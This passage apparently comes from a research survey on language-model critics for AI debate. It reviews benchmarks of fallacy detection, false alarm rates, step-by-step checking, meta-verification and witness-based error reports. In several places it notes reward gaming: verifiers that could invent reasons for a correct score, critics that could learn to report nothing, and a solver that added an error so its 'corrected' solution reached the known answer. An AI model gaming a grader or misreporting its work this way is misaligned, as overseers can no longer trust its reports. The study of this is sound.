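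Harmless repetition can look like circular reasoning. A speaker may restate a claim for emphasis, as in "Nobody is above the law. However powerful you are, it applies to you." The second sentence isn't meant as a reason for the first. Words like "because" and "so" usually show whether a speaker is giving a reason, so a reconstruction that adds them can make repetition look circular.

A speaker may also be applying a definition. The step from C to B in the drug argument comes close to this, since "good value" roughly means that the benefits justify the cost. The step adds little, but it shows the listener what to check. "They are cousins, because his mother is her mother's sister" also applies a definition, and it would persuade someone who knew the family but hadn't thought about what "cousin" means.

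Two claims can also support each other legitimately. In a crossword, an across answer and a down answer that share a letter each make the other more likely, and each has its own clue as independent evidence. If only one answer fits its clue, that clue also supports the other answer, but using the other answer as further support for the first would count the same evidence twice.

An explanation can look circular because it describes a real cycle of causes. "Depositors panic because the bank is in trouble, and the bank is in trouble because depositors panic" may be a good explanation of a bank run. A critic working from a reasoning chain could mistake it for a circular argument if the chain doesn't separate causes from reasons. R-Debater's notation has different predicates for the two, but neither appears in its translation of the globalisation example.

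### How well models find circular steps

Models also mistake circularity for contradiction. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) tested four open models on sets of statements about one another's truth. For example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. This loop is consistent if A and B are true and C is false. Bae compared 56 consistent loops with almost identical sets in which constants replaced the references that closed the loop. The models called the loops inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the other sets. The puzzles are only a rough guide to debates, because their statements depend on each other for truth, while the claims in a circular argument depend on each other for support. But a critic that made the same error would tell the judge that the opponent's claims cannot all be true, when the opponent had only failed to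 support them.

The best-known test of circularity is part of *PRMBench*, a benchmark for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of flaw into correct solutions to mathematics problems, and added a ninth category of correct alternative solutions. The benchmark includes 758 solutions with circular logic. The score combines performance on faulty and correct steps, so false alarms lower it. Random guessing scores about 50.

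| Reader | Circular-logic score on PRMBench |
|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 63.8 |
| o1-mini (on a small subset) | 63.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, the best process reward model | 62.8 |
| Average of 14 process reward models | 52.9 |

The human score is weak evidence. Three volunteers divided the nine categories between them, with 50 examples per category, so the score for circular logic appears to come from one person.

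A bigger problem is what PRMBench means by circular logic. Song and colleagues define it as reasoning that goes from A to C, back to A and then on to B, when it could have gone straight from A to B. They class this as a form of redundancy. Cutting out the detour leaves a correct solution, whereas cutting the circular step out of the drug argument leaves a conclusion with no support. A model could do well on this test by noticing that a solution repeats itself, and still miss a conclusion that someone has reworded and used as a premise. (The phrase has a further, unrelated meaning in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that get stuck repeating themselves.)

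Later results are higher but inconclusive. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that retraining raised one small reward model's circular-logic score on PRMBench from 55.0 to 59.3. Zheng and colleagues, who inserted circular arguments into medical reasoning, report 75.4 for GPT-5.4, an average of 70.4 for nine leading models, and 88.1 for a small model they trained themselves. These medical scores cover every step in any chain that contains a circular one, and the faulty chains have 3.3 faulty steps on average. GPT-5.4's score and the nine-model average are both the same on these chains as on the whole benchmark, so the scores probably reflect how well the models find medical errors in general.

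A better test for debate would use pairs of arguments like the drug example. One version would support C with a reworded conclusion, and the other with an independent reason, such as a trial result. Researchers could make the rewording less and less like the original to find when the critic stops detecting the circularity. The versions with independent reasons would show how often it reports circularity that isn't there.

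### When a generalisation goes too far

"Both my flights with this airline were late, so its flights are always late" is a clear overgeneralisation, because the speaker draws a conclusion about every flight from only two. "Both my flights were late, so I'd allow some extra time" rests on the same two cases, but the conclusion is modest and following the advice is only a small inconvenience. "Of 2,000 flights picked at random last year, 600 were late, so about 30% of the airline's flights last year were late" is a fair induction, even though the speaker knows nothing about most of the flights.

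A critic therefore has to compare the strength of the claim with the evidence, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose a speaker has looked at n randomly chosen cases and found no exceptions. If the true share of exceptions were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of exceptions that the evidence leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

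If ten cases show no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be 26%, and if a hundred show none, it could still be 3%. A partial sample can't rule out exceptions entirely, so a claim about "all" cases never strictly follows from one, although a claim about "nearly all" often does.

The formula assumes random selection, but speakers in a debate seldom have randomly selected cases. Ten thousand replies to a poll on a cycling website are poor evidence of what drivers think. How much the cases vary also matters. One careful measurement of the melting point of pure copper is enough to generalise to other pure copper, because samples hardly differ in this respect, but one interview is not enough to generalise about voters. The critic can usually find the claim and the number of cases in the argument, but often needs outside knowledge to judge how the speaker selected the cases or how much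 they vary.

The wording of a claim can also mislead a critic. "Dogs bite when they're frightened" is a rule of thumb, and one placid dog doesn't refute it. A critic that reads it as "all frightened dogs bite" is attacking a stronger claim than the speaker made. A single example can also be enough to support a claim. A bakery that switched to deliveries within a week is enough to show that small firms *can* adapt quickly, though not that they adapt faster than large ones.

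One of the arguments in ArgBench calls a meteorologist unreliable for getting May's rainfall wrong. Qwen3-32B, an open model, wondered whether this was an attack on the person before deciding, correctly, that it generalises from one bad forecast. Models often do worse than this. Ajjour and colleagues give a detailed breakdown for three open models, and their best scores on four tasks were:

| Task | Best score (maximum 1) |
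|---|---|
| Choose the premise that links a reason to a claim | 0.908 |
| Decide whether a forum post attacks the person instead of the argument | 0.873 |
| Name which of 13 fallacies an argument commits | 0.514 |
| Find and name the fallacies in election debates | 0.126 |

The scores for naming fallacies average over all the types, so they don't show how well the models recognise overgeneralisation. The last score is low partly because a model had to copy out exactly the text that the annotators had marked, and being a few words off counted as a miss. But that task is the closest of the four to what R-Debater's critic does, since the model has to find the flaws in a speech as well as name them, and can answer that a passage contains none. In the 13-fallacy test, every argument is fallacious and the prompt doesn't offer "no fallacy" as an answer, so the score doesn't measure false alarms.

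Asking the models to reason step by step mostly made them worse at naming the 13 fallacies. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.483 to 0.300, and Qwen3-32B's from 0.402 to 0.214. Some of the drop is an artefact of the test. Across the reasoning tasks, Qwen ran out of space before answering in 78% of cases, often because it kept reconsidering labels, and the researchers then gave it a random answer. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from 2025, averaged 0.560 over the five reasoning tasks, only a little better than Llama's 0.526. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but some of the difficulty comes from the labels themselves, and a stronger model would not remove it.

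### One faulty step, two labels

Another argument in ArgBench is that there must be objective rights and wrongs in the universe, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. (The original has "right" where it presumably means "wrong".) The official label is "appeal to emotion". Llama 3.3 70B's output was "false dilemma", with the explanation that the speaker ignores other moral views, such as relativism, that still allow people to condemn torture. Ajjour and colleagues count this as an error and say the model missed the appeal to the audience's sympathy.

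Both labels fit. The speaker chose an example meant to shock, but the argument would fail at the same step if the example were dropping litter. The speaker assumes, without giving a reason, that people can't call anything wrong unless there are objective values. On R-Debater's list, this would be an unsupported assumption. A judge who read only "appeal to emotion" might discount the shocking example and still accept the assumption. Llama's answer scored zero but would have helped the judge more, because it included the step that fails and the reason it fails.

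If a report does both of these things, the label adds little, but a wrong label can do harm because it affects how the opponent replies. Suppose a critic calls the meteorologist argument a personal attack. The opponent can fairly answer that the meteorologist's reliability was the subject, and the judge may dismiss the report even though one bad forecast is poor evidence of unreliability. If the critic had said "this is only one forecast", the opponent would have needed to produce more forecasts.

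Researchers who test critics could therefore give most of the marks for finding the faulty step and explaining it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with 888 proofs written by models. Mathematicians marked the errors in each proof and separated fatal ones from those that a small correction would fix. The proofs are harder to judge than most, because the researchers kept those on which an automatic checker had been inconsistent. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the mathematicians'. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 37.9% and 35.0%. Scoring only the verdict therefore overstates a critic's ability to find errors, and scoring the fallacy's name, as ArgBench does, can understate how useful a critic is.

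## False alarms, missed flaws and the wording of the prompt

Most of the fallacy tests described so far used only fallacious arguments, so they can't show how often a model objects to a good one. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Socrates or Smartypants*. They took 502 posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions, such as "If coconuts have hair and produce milk, why aren't they mammals?", and labelled them using 14 types of fallacy. They mixed these with 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 then had to say whether each sentence contained a logical error.

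All nine models caught nearly every fallacy, but they also wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences. One of these was "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board." Claude 3.7 called the advice too general and labelled it an "accident fallacy", which means applying a general rule to a case that should be an exception. But "it is best to" marks the advice as a rule of thumb, which already allows for exceptions.

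Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, tended to raise more false alarms. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer directly, had the best balance of precision and recall. Xu, Ding and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models overanalyse. One exception was o3-mini, a reasoning model that came third of the nine. It also applied the fewest labels, 1,139 across the 502 posts, compared with 1,836 from Claude 3.7 in its extended thinking mode. How readily a model flags flaws may matter more than whether it reasons first.

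The near-perfect recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the forum's jokes are meant to be absurd. The prompt may also have encouraged false alarms. It tells the model it will receive "sentences with logical errors", and only afterwards asks whether the sentence contains one. R-Debater's instruction to find "all" flaws has the same problem. The experiment had no neutral prompt for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the models' own tendency to find fault.

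### Three prompts for the same arguments

The most direct evidence on wording comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The study used short chains of reasoning about moral questions, each based on a picture and a brief description of a situation. GPT-4V wrote the sound chains, and GPT-5.2 and two people checked them. Park and colleagues then planted errors. To create an omission, they deleted a step the conclusion depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one. In other chains, they inserted a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

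The study compared three prompts. The first, a generic prompt, asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the model to check whether the conclusion needed a premise that was missing.

| Prompt | False alarm rate | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
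|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also targets omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the error types more than doubled the share of omissions caught, with no increase in false alarms. This is the best support so far for giving a critic a list of flaws, as R-Debater does. The share of contradictions caught rose from 75% to 98%, so Park and colleagues go too far in describing the detection of contradictions and invented details as "largely insensitive" to wording.

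When the prompt targeted omissions, the model caught another 11% of them, but it now raised false alarms on half of all sound chains. It also caught fewer contradictions and fewer invented details. The focus on omissions may have led it to report a missing premise where it should have reported a different flaw.

The test probably exaggerates the benefit of the definitions. While building it, the researchers had a model check each chain against the same definitions. If the model found an error in a sound chain, or missed the planted error in an altered one, they made a new version. A prompt containing those definitions should do well on examples selected this way, so its real advantage on omissions is probably smaller than 48 percentage points.

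Park and colleagues don't name the model they used for this comparison or say how many chains they tested it on. They used GPT-5.2 for labelling elsewhere in the study, so it is the most likely candidate. The number of chains matters because the two false alarm rates, both measured at 20%, may not be exactly equal. With 100 sound chains, for example, each rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

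R-Debater's prompt may not get the same benefit. It names the flaws to look for but doesn't define them, and it lacks the words "if any". The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which helped.

### What a flaw report is worth when flaws are rare

The precision of these prompts, like that of any critic, depends on how common flaws are. Let b be the share of chains with a step missing, r the share of those that the critic catches, and f the false alarm rate. If all the other chains are sound, then

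precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

| Prompt | Precision if 10% of chains are flawed | Precision if 50% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15% | 61% |
| Defines the error types | 31% | 80% |
| Also targets omissions | 17% | 64% |

Even with the best of the three prompts, more than two thirds of the reports would be false alarms if one chain in ten were flawed.

Suppose the critic reads 1,000 chains, of which 100 are missing a step. With the definitions alone, it makes 79 correct reports and 180 false ones. Adding the instruction about omissions raises these to 90 and 450. That is 11 more correct reports and 270 more false alarms, so the instruction is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is at least 25 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If half the chains are flawed, it brings 55 more correct reports and 150 more false alarms, and the ratio drops to about 3. The targeted prompt might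 therefore suit an investigation of a model that people already distrust, but it would be a poor choice for routine checks of mostly good work.

A judge can do this calculation quickly using odds. A flaw report multiplies the odds that a chain is flawed by r/f, which is about 1.6 for the generic prompt, 4 for the one with definitions and 1.8 for the targeted one. If the odds were 1 to 9 (10%) beforehand, a report from the generic prompt raises them only to about 1.6 to 9 (15%).

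When the critic reports no flaw, the chain is less likely to have one. If 10% of chains are flawed, the chance that a step is missing falls to about 3% when the critic with definitions finds nothing, but only to 9% with the generic prompt.

These figures are somewhat generous to the critic, because any flaw it reports in a flawed chain counts as the real one.

### Why checking every step adds false alarms

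A critic can catch more flaws by examining each step separately. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), when GPT-4 was new, that this also made models reject sound reasoning more often. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators or a program marked the first mistake in each solution.

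To find mistakes, the models either read the whole solution and named the faulty step, gave a yes or no for each step, or reasoned about each step before giving a verdict on it. The table shows how often GPT-4 failed to accept a solution that contained no mistake.

| Puzzle | Average number of steps | Whole solution at once | Each step, yes or no | Each step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
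| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 2% | 21% | 86% |
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 12% | 18% | 41% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 47% | 53% | 73% |

Tyen and colleagues suggest that the more often a model checks a solution, the more chances it has to find a mistake that isn't there. If the chance of a false alarm at each sound step is p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

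1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A critic with a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step would report at least one flaw in about 64% of sound 20-step arguments (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twenty steps is a realistic length, since R-Debater's translator turned two short speeches on globalisation into 23 predicates. To keep false alarms to 5% of sound 20-step arguments, the critic could object to only about one sound step in 390.

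Both step-by-step methods made one check per step, so the number of checks can't fully explain the false alarms. On the bracket puzzles, reasoning about each step, which made the checks longer, raised the false alarm rate from 21% to 86%. With 24.5 steps per solution, this means the chance of a false alarm at each step rose from roughly 1% to 8%.

Reasoning about each step sometimes helped. When tracking objects, GPT-4 located 92% of the mistakes this way, compared with 63% when it only answered yes or no, and it raised hardly any more false alarms. These solutions were short, and following a few swaps is a task where working through the details helps.

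The formula also overstates the problem if the critic tends to repeat the same errors. Kong and colleagues, whose collection of 888 proofs appeared in the previous section, trained a model to check proofs. In one version, the model read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no fault on any reading. A single reading accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, so eight independent readings would have accepted only 19%, but the model's eight readings accepted 79.4%. Reading eight times also raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%. The test used only 94 proofs, but the gap between 19% and 79.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

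A model tends to miss the same flaws each time it checks an argument. When Park and colleagues ran a model five times on each of 50 chains with a missing step, each run caught 28.4% of the omissions on average. If the runs had been independent, at least one of the five would have caught about 81% of the omissions, but the five runs together caught only 42%. In the same test, the model caught every contradiction on every run. Rerunning a critic therefore does little to recover the omissions it misses.

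Checks on different steps of an argument are probably more independent than these repeated readings of the same step, because different steps have less in common. The real false alarm rate for a 20-step argument should be between 5% and 64%.

R-Debater's critic avoids most of this problem by reading the whole chain at once, but its list of six flaws could have a similar effect. If the model checked for each flaw separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag about 26% of sound arguments. The comparison of three prompts is mildly reassuring, because adding three definitions to a single prompt didn't raise the false alarm rate.

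### Finding the faulty step

A model can be right that an argument is flawed and still point to the wrong step. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o identified it in 54.5% of 1,002 school-level solutions and 39.3% of a harder set. Random guessing would have scored 18% and 10% respectively.

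The researchers then gave the models a correct solution to compare with the faulty one. GPT-4o's scores rose to 63.6% and 43.7%, so it still often missed the error. Whether a model could solve the problem itself barely predicted whether it could find the error. These results make it less likely that a critic who knows the answer can easily show a judge where the opponent went wrong.

The task was hard partly because the correct solution often took a different route from the faulty one. Most models did better if they first rewrote the correct solution to follow the faulty one's method, which took GPT-4o to 49.4% on the harder set. But the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, fell from 45.0% with no help to 19.1% on the school-level set. It often left the original error in its "corrected" version, then made another error further on so that the solution still reached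 the known answer. A model that rewrites an opponent's argument to reach a particular conclusion could do the same.

The type of mistake affected where the models placed the error. They usually placed a misunderstanding of the question at a much later step than the one where it occurred. In a debate, an opponent might misread the motion at the start and then reason well from the misreading. A critic with the same weakness would object to one of the later steps, which the opponent could defend.

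These tests included only wrong solutions, so they don't provide a false alarm rate. Kong and colleagues tested both valid and invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 often gave a bad explanation even when it was right to reject a proof, and it also rejected 21% of the valid ones. In 94 of the 95 false alarms the researchers examined, the model had been too strict. It rejected proofs for leaving out steps that mathematicians customarily omit, for using equivalent formulations or for harmless choices of notation.

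Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite weakness of accepting proofs too readily. It rejected fewer than 4% of valid proofs but missed nearly two thirds of the invalid ones. If one proof in ten were invalid, about 54% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Which model is more useful depends on whether the judge cares more about avoiding false alarms or catching invalid proofs.

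A critic that objects to notation can still miss serious errors. GPT-5.5 was strict, but of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted in the error analysis, 88% contained either faulty reasoning, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments, or structural problems, such as incomplete arguments.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested the common assumption that a model will judge more carefully if it has to explain itself. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and had five models decide whether each program did what the task description required. The shortest prompt asked for a yes or no, another asked for an explanation as well, and the longest asked the model to explain and fix any program it rejected.

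The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. (In the paper these rejections are "false negatives", because accepting a program counts as the positive result.)

| Model | Yes or no | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
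| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and Gemini and Mistral became slightly more accurate about correct programs. But all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and the same was true on the two other sets of tasks.

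GPT-4o changed the most. On a larger set called MBPP, its false alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. It was then rejecting nearly every program, so it accepted almost no faulty ones. If half the programs were faulty, only about 53% of its rejections would be correct. The rate more than doubled when only the prompt changed, and ambiguity in the short task descriptions doesn't explain that increase, though it may have made some of the rejections reasonable.

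The longest prompt required a yes or no before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the rejections. The prompt may have made rejection look like the expected answer, because it asked for an explanation and a fix only after a "no". R-Debater's prompt has the same feature. This feature can't be the only cause, though, because the middle prompt asked for an explanation of either verdict and GPT-4o still rejected far more correct programs.

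Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong in some general way, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, the model invented a requirement that wasn't in the task description. It reported nonexistent mistakes at the limits of a range in 13.2% and misread the description in 11.7%.

R-Debater's instruction to cite claims should reduce the vague complaints, but it helps less with invented requirements, because a critic can quote a claim accurately and then demand evidence that the argument doesn't need.

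Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, it identified the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. Its explanation nearly always described the symptom correctly, but often said only that the program gave the wrong output. Asking for more text had produced more objections, but the diagnoses were still unreliable.

Most of these models are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent, was less sensitive to the prompt than GPT-4o, but it rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs even when the prompt required only a yes-or-no answer.

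### When someone acts on a false alarm

A false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each answer. When the reviewer rejected one, Gemini read the criticism and could revise its answer once.

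| | Solver reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 |

When the solver reviewed its own answers, it caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, did as the reviewer. But it also rejected 35% of its correct answers. Its final score of 58 was not significantly better than the original 52, whereas the improvement from 52 to 64 was significant. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance.

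One of the spoiled answers shows how convincing a false alarm can be. The solver had correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through sets of three points. The reviewer objected that these sets might not all give different circles, and cited the nine-point circle as support. The nine-point circle is well known in geometry, which made the objection look expert. The solver then changed its answer to 7.

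The solver changed its answer after only 3 of the 18 false alarms, and all 3 answers became wrong. The other 15 stayed correct because the solver didn't act on the criticism, so the low number of spoiled answers was not due to the quality of the reviews. If it had changed its answer every time, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, fewer than with no review at all.

Suppose instead that a debate judge believes an answer is right when the reviewer accepts it and wrong when the reviewer rejects it. On these 100 problems, the judge would be right 75 times with the self-reviewer and 78 times with gpt-oss-20b. But if 90% of the answers were correct and the reviewers kept the same error rates, the judge would be right 67% of the time with the self-reviewer and 94% with gpt-oss-20b. A judge who believed every answer without review would be right 90% of the time, so the self-reviewer would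 make the judge much less accurate, even though it finds 85% of the errors.

Tanveer describes the study as a pilot, and its setup may have affected the comparison. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could have led them to complain about missing steps. A provider's limits also cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and the study counted these as acceptances. This would have reduced both the model's false alarms and the number of errors it caught.

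### From proofs and programs to speeches

The evidence on step-by-step checking, finding the faulty step, asking for fixes and revising answers comes from puzzles, mathematics and code, where errors are mostly matters of fact. If a critic says that a program fails, someone can run it. But experts may disagree about whether a speaker has overgeneralised, with no test to settle it, and they would then calculate different false alarm rates from the same reports.

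The percentages therefore don't carry over to speeches. In any subject, though, a report of a flaw is more likely to be correct when a higher share of the arguments are flawed, and debate speeches probably contain more flaws than textbook programs. But critics may raise even more false alarms about missing steps in speeches. GPT-5.5 was too strict about omissions that every mathematician accepts, and speakers leave out far more than mathematicians do, with no agreed rules about what they may omit.

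Other results came from ordinary prose, but most sentences in the Reddit test were too short to contain much of an argument. The moral reasoning that Park and colleagues used is closer to a debate, and they also tested 800 people on it. Each person read one chain of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. Only 4% of readers reported an error in a sound chain that reached the accepted verdict, compared with 27% when a sound chain reached the opposite verdict. Disagreement also helped readers find real errors, raising the share who noticed a contradiction from 55% to 82%.

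Some of those 27% may have been right, because a chain that leads to a conclusion most people reject could well contain a bad premise. Even so, objections from people who accept a conclusion seem to be better evidence of a flaw. Readers of chains with the accepted verdict reported an error about 14 times as often when there was a real contradiction as when the chain was sound, compared with only 3 times as often for readers of chains with the opposite verdict. The figure of 14 is very uncertain because the 4% was just a handful of people.

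A critic in a debate is usually in the second position, because its job is to oppose the conclusion. If models react to disagreement as these readers did, giving the critic a side will help it find real flaws but also make it object more often to sound arguments for the right answer.

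## Checking that a reported flaw is real

A critic that has to oppose an argument will raise some false alarms, so it makes sense to check each reported flaw before a judge relies on it. A second model, the checker, can read the argument with one report and decide whether the flaw is real. This should be easier than the critic's task of searching the whole argument, because the report identifies where to look.

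If one chain in ten lacked a step, the best of the three prompts compared earlier would produce 79 correct reports and 180 false ones. A checker that confirmed 90% of the correct reports and 30% of the false ones would pass about 71 correct reports and 54 false ones to the judge, raising precision from 31% to 57%. But if the checker made many of the same mistakes as the critic and confirmed 80% of the false reports, precision would reach only 33%.

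### Rewarding a verifier for real flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had to deal with invented flaws while training a model to grade mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. Apart from a check on formatting, the verifier's reward at first depended only on how close the two scores were:

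R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematicians'.

This formula doesn't include the issues that the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero. A verifier that gives it 0 but reports a flaw in a valid use of induction still earns the full reward. Training this way could produce a model that recognises bad proofs by their general appearance and makes up the reasons.

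Shao and colleagues addressed this with "meta-verification". Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model to predict those grades. An analysis earns 0 if none of the flaws it reports is real, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and the wording and score are also accurate. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade, so the false complaint about induction now earns nothing, even with the right score.

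The meta-verifier has to check that the proof contains what the analysis attributes to it. A similar check on R-Debater's critic would have caught the word "all", which the critic added to the Generation Z speaker's claim about isolated incidents.

The meta-verifier doesn't lower an analysis's grade for missing flaws. If an analysis finds nothing wrong with a terrible proof, the meta-verifier must treat its empty list of flaws as reasonable. The verifier can't exploit this by reporting no flaws, because giving 1 to a proof worth 0 earns no reward for the score. A debate critic usually has no expert score to be compared with, so if its reward depended only on its reports passing a check, it could learn to report almost nothing.

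With meta-verification in the reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high grades from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from false reports that the meta-verifier accepts, much as the solver in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues won more approval while getting fewer answers right. Having experts grade the analyses again would show how much of the gain is real.

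Shao and colleagues also used the method to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and a reported flaw counted only if a majority of meta-verifications confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. The team says the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

### Reports that come with a witness

A checker's confirmation of a flaw is still only an opinion. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask critics for a "witness", which is evidence of an error that someone can verify by reading only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample or two statements that contradict each other.

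*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. The problem concerned a rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. A model's solution, which expert annotators had accepted, claimed that every cut must then run all the way across. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the bottom half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, and no three pieces share a corner, because the top piece has no corner where the two cuts meet. Anyone can check this in a few seconds by drawing it, even if they could never have followed the solution.

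Marro and colleagues propose a scheme in which a verifier with limited time can uphold a report, reject it or leave it unresolved. They require that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. If it meets that requirement, an upheld report establishes that the answer contains an error, but the lack of one shows only that these critics found nothing they could prove.

In one study, eight models wrote mathematics questions and criticised one another's answers. The critics reported errors in 618 answers. Panels of other models unanimously upheld 566 of these reports and unanimously rejected 10, and people with advanced degrees ruled on most of the others. A report failed if the answer was wrong for a reason other than the one reported, or if the complaint was only about presentation.

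In the paper, replacing the human adjudicators with a model as weak as GPT-3.5 hardly changed the final ranking of the eight models. This is limited evidence that weak models can do the adjudicators' work, because people had decided only a few dozen disputes, too few for the ranking to change much. In one example in the paper, GPT-3.5 explained that a critique was valid and then ruled against it.

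In the other, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with 95% of its verdicts on other models' answers. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that nearly all the agreement was on one verdict. A critic that gave that verdict every time would have agreed with the stronger model about as often.

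### Which flaws allow a compact witness

Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn against applying the method where errors don't leave evidence that can be checked. Only some flaws in debate speeches leave such evidence.

| Flaw | What the critic can show | What the checker still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | All the conflicting claims, quoted | Whether they concern the same sense and time, and whether the speaker withdrew one |
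| Circular reasoning | Every claim in the loop, quoted in order | Whether the reworded claims mean the same, and whether anything outside the loop supports them |
| Temporal mismatch | The date of the evidence and the date of the claim | Whether anything relevant changed in between |
| Overgeneralisation | The broad claim and the cases behind it | Whether those cases are typical |
| Missing link | An imaginary case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails | Whether the case is likely enough to matter |
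| Unsupported assumption | The claim, and the fact that no reason follows it | Whether a reason appears elsewhere, and whether the claim needs one |

The last kind of flaw is the hardest to prove because a critic can't quote a reason that isn't there. If c₁ to cₙ are the opponent's other claims, a contradiction between two claims has the form

∃i,j (cᵢ and cⱼ cannot both be true),

and two quotations are enough to show it. A report that claim p has no support has the form

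∀i (cᵢ does not support p),

so the checker has to read everything the opponent said.

A false report that a claim lacks support is easy to refute, because the opponent only has to quote the supporting passage. It would therefore make sense to let the opponent answer these reports before the judge sees them. If the opponent can't find any support, the judge can be fairly sure that it is missing, but still has to decide whether the claim needed it.

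Marro and colleagues treat missing support as a separate complaint, called "obscurity". The critic claims that nobody can check the answer because a particular step is missing or unexplained. This is a weaker claim than saying the answer is wrong, but if the complaint is upheld, the answer still loses. That rule suits a contest to write checkable proofs, but not a judge who has to decide what is true.

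### Writing reports that a checker can test

Nie and colleagues designed their system for experts who have time to read only a few of the proofs that AI models produce. It has to discard as many bad proofs as possible while discarding hardly any good ones. A model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text provided. A checker then examines each proposed error separately.

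The first prompt sets four conditions for reporting an error:

1. Quote the text exactly. For a contradiction, quote both passages.
2. Explain why the step fails.
3. Trace the failure to the conclusion, or to something the conclusion needs.
4. Leave out gaps that a competent reader could fill without a new idea, such as routine algebra.

If the model finds nothing, it returns an empty list.

The checker labels each report "not real", "minor" or "substantial". If the report relies on a counterexample, the checker must make sure that the example satisfies every condition of the claim it is meant to disprove. It must also distinguish a missing explanation from a false conclusion. In borderline cases, the first model should report a serious gap, because the checker will look again. The checker, however, is told that rejecting a good solution is worse than missing a bad one.

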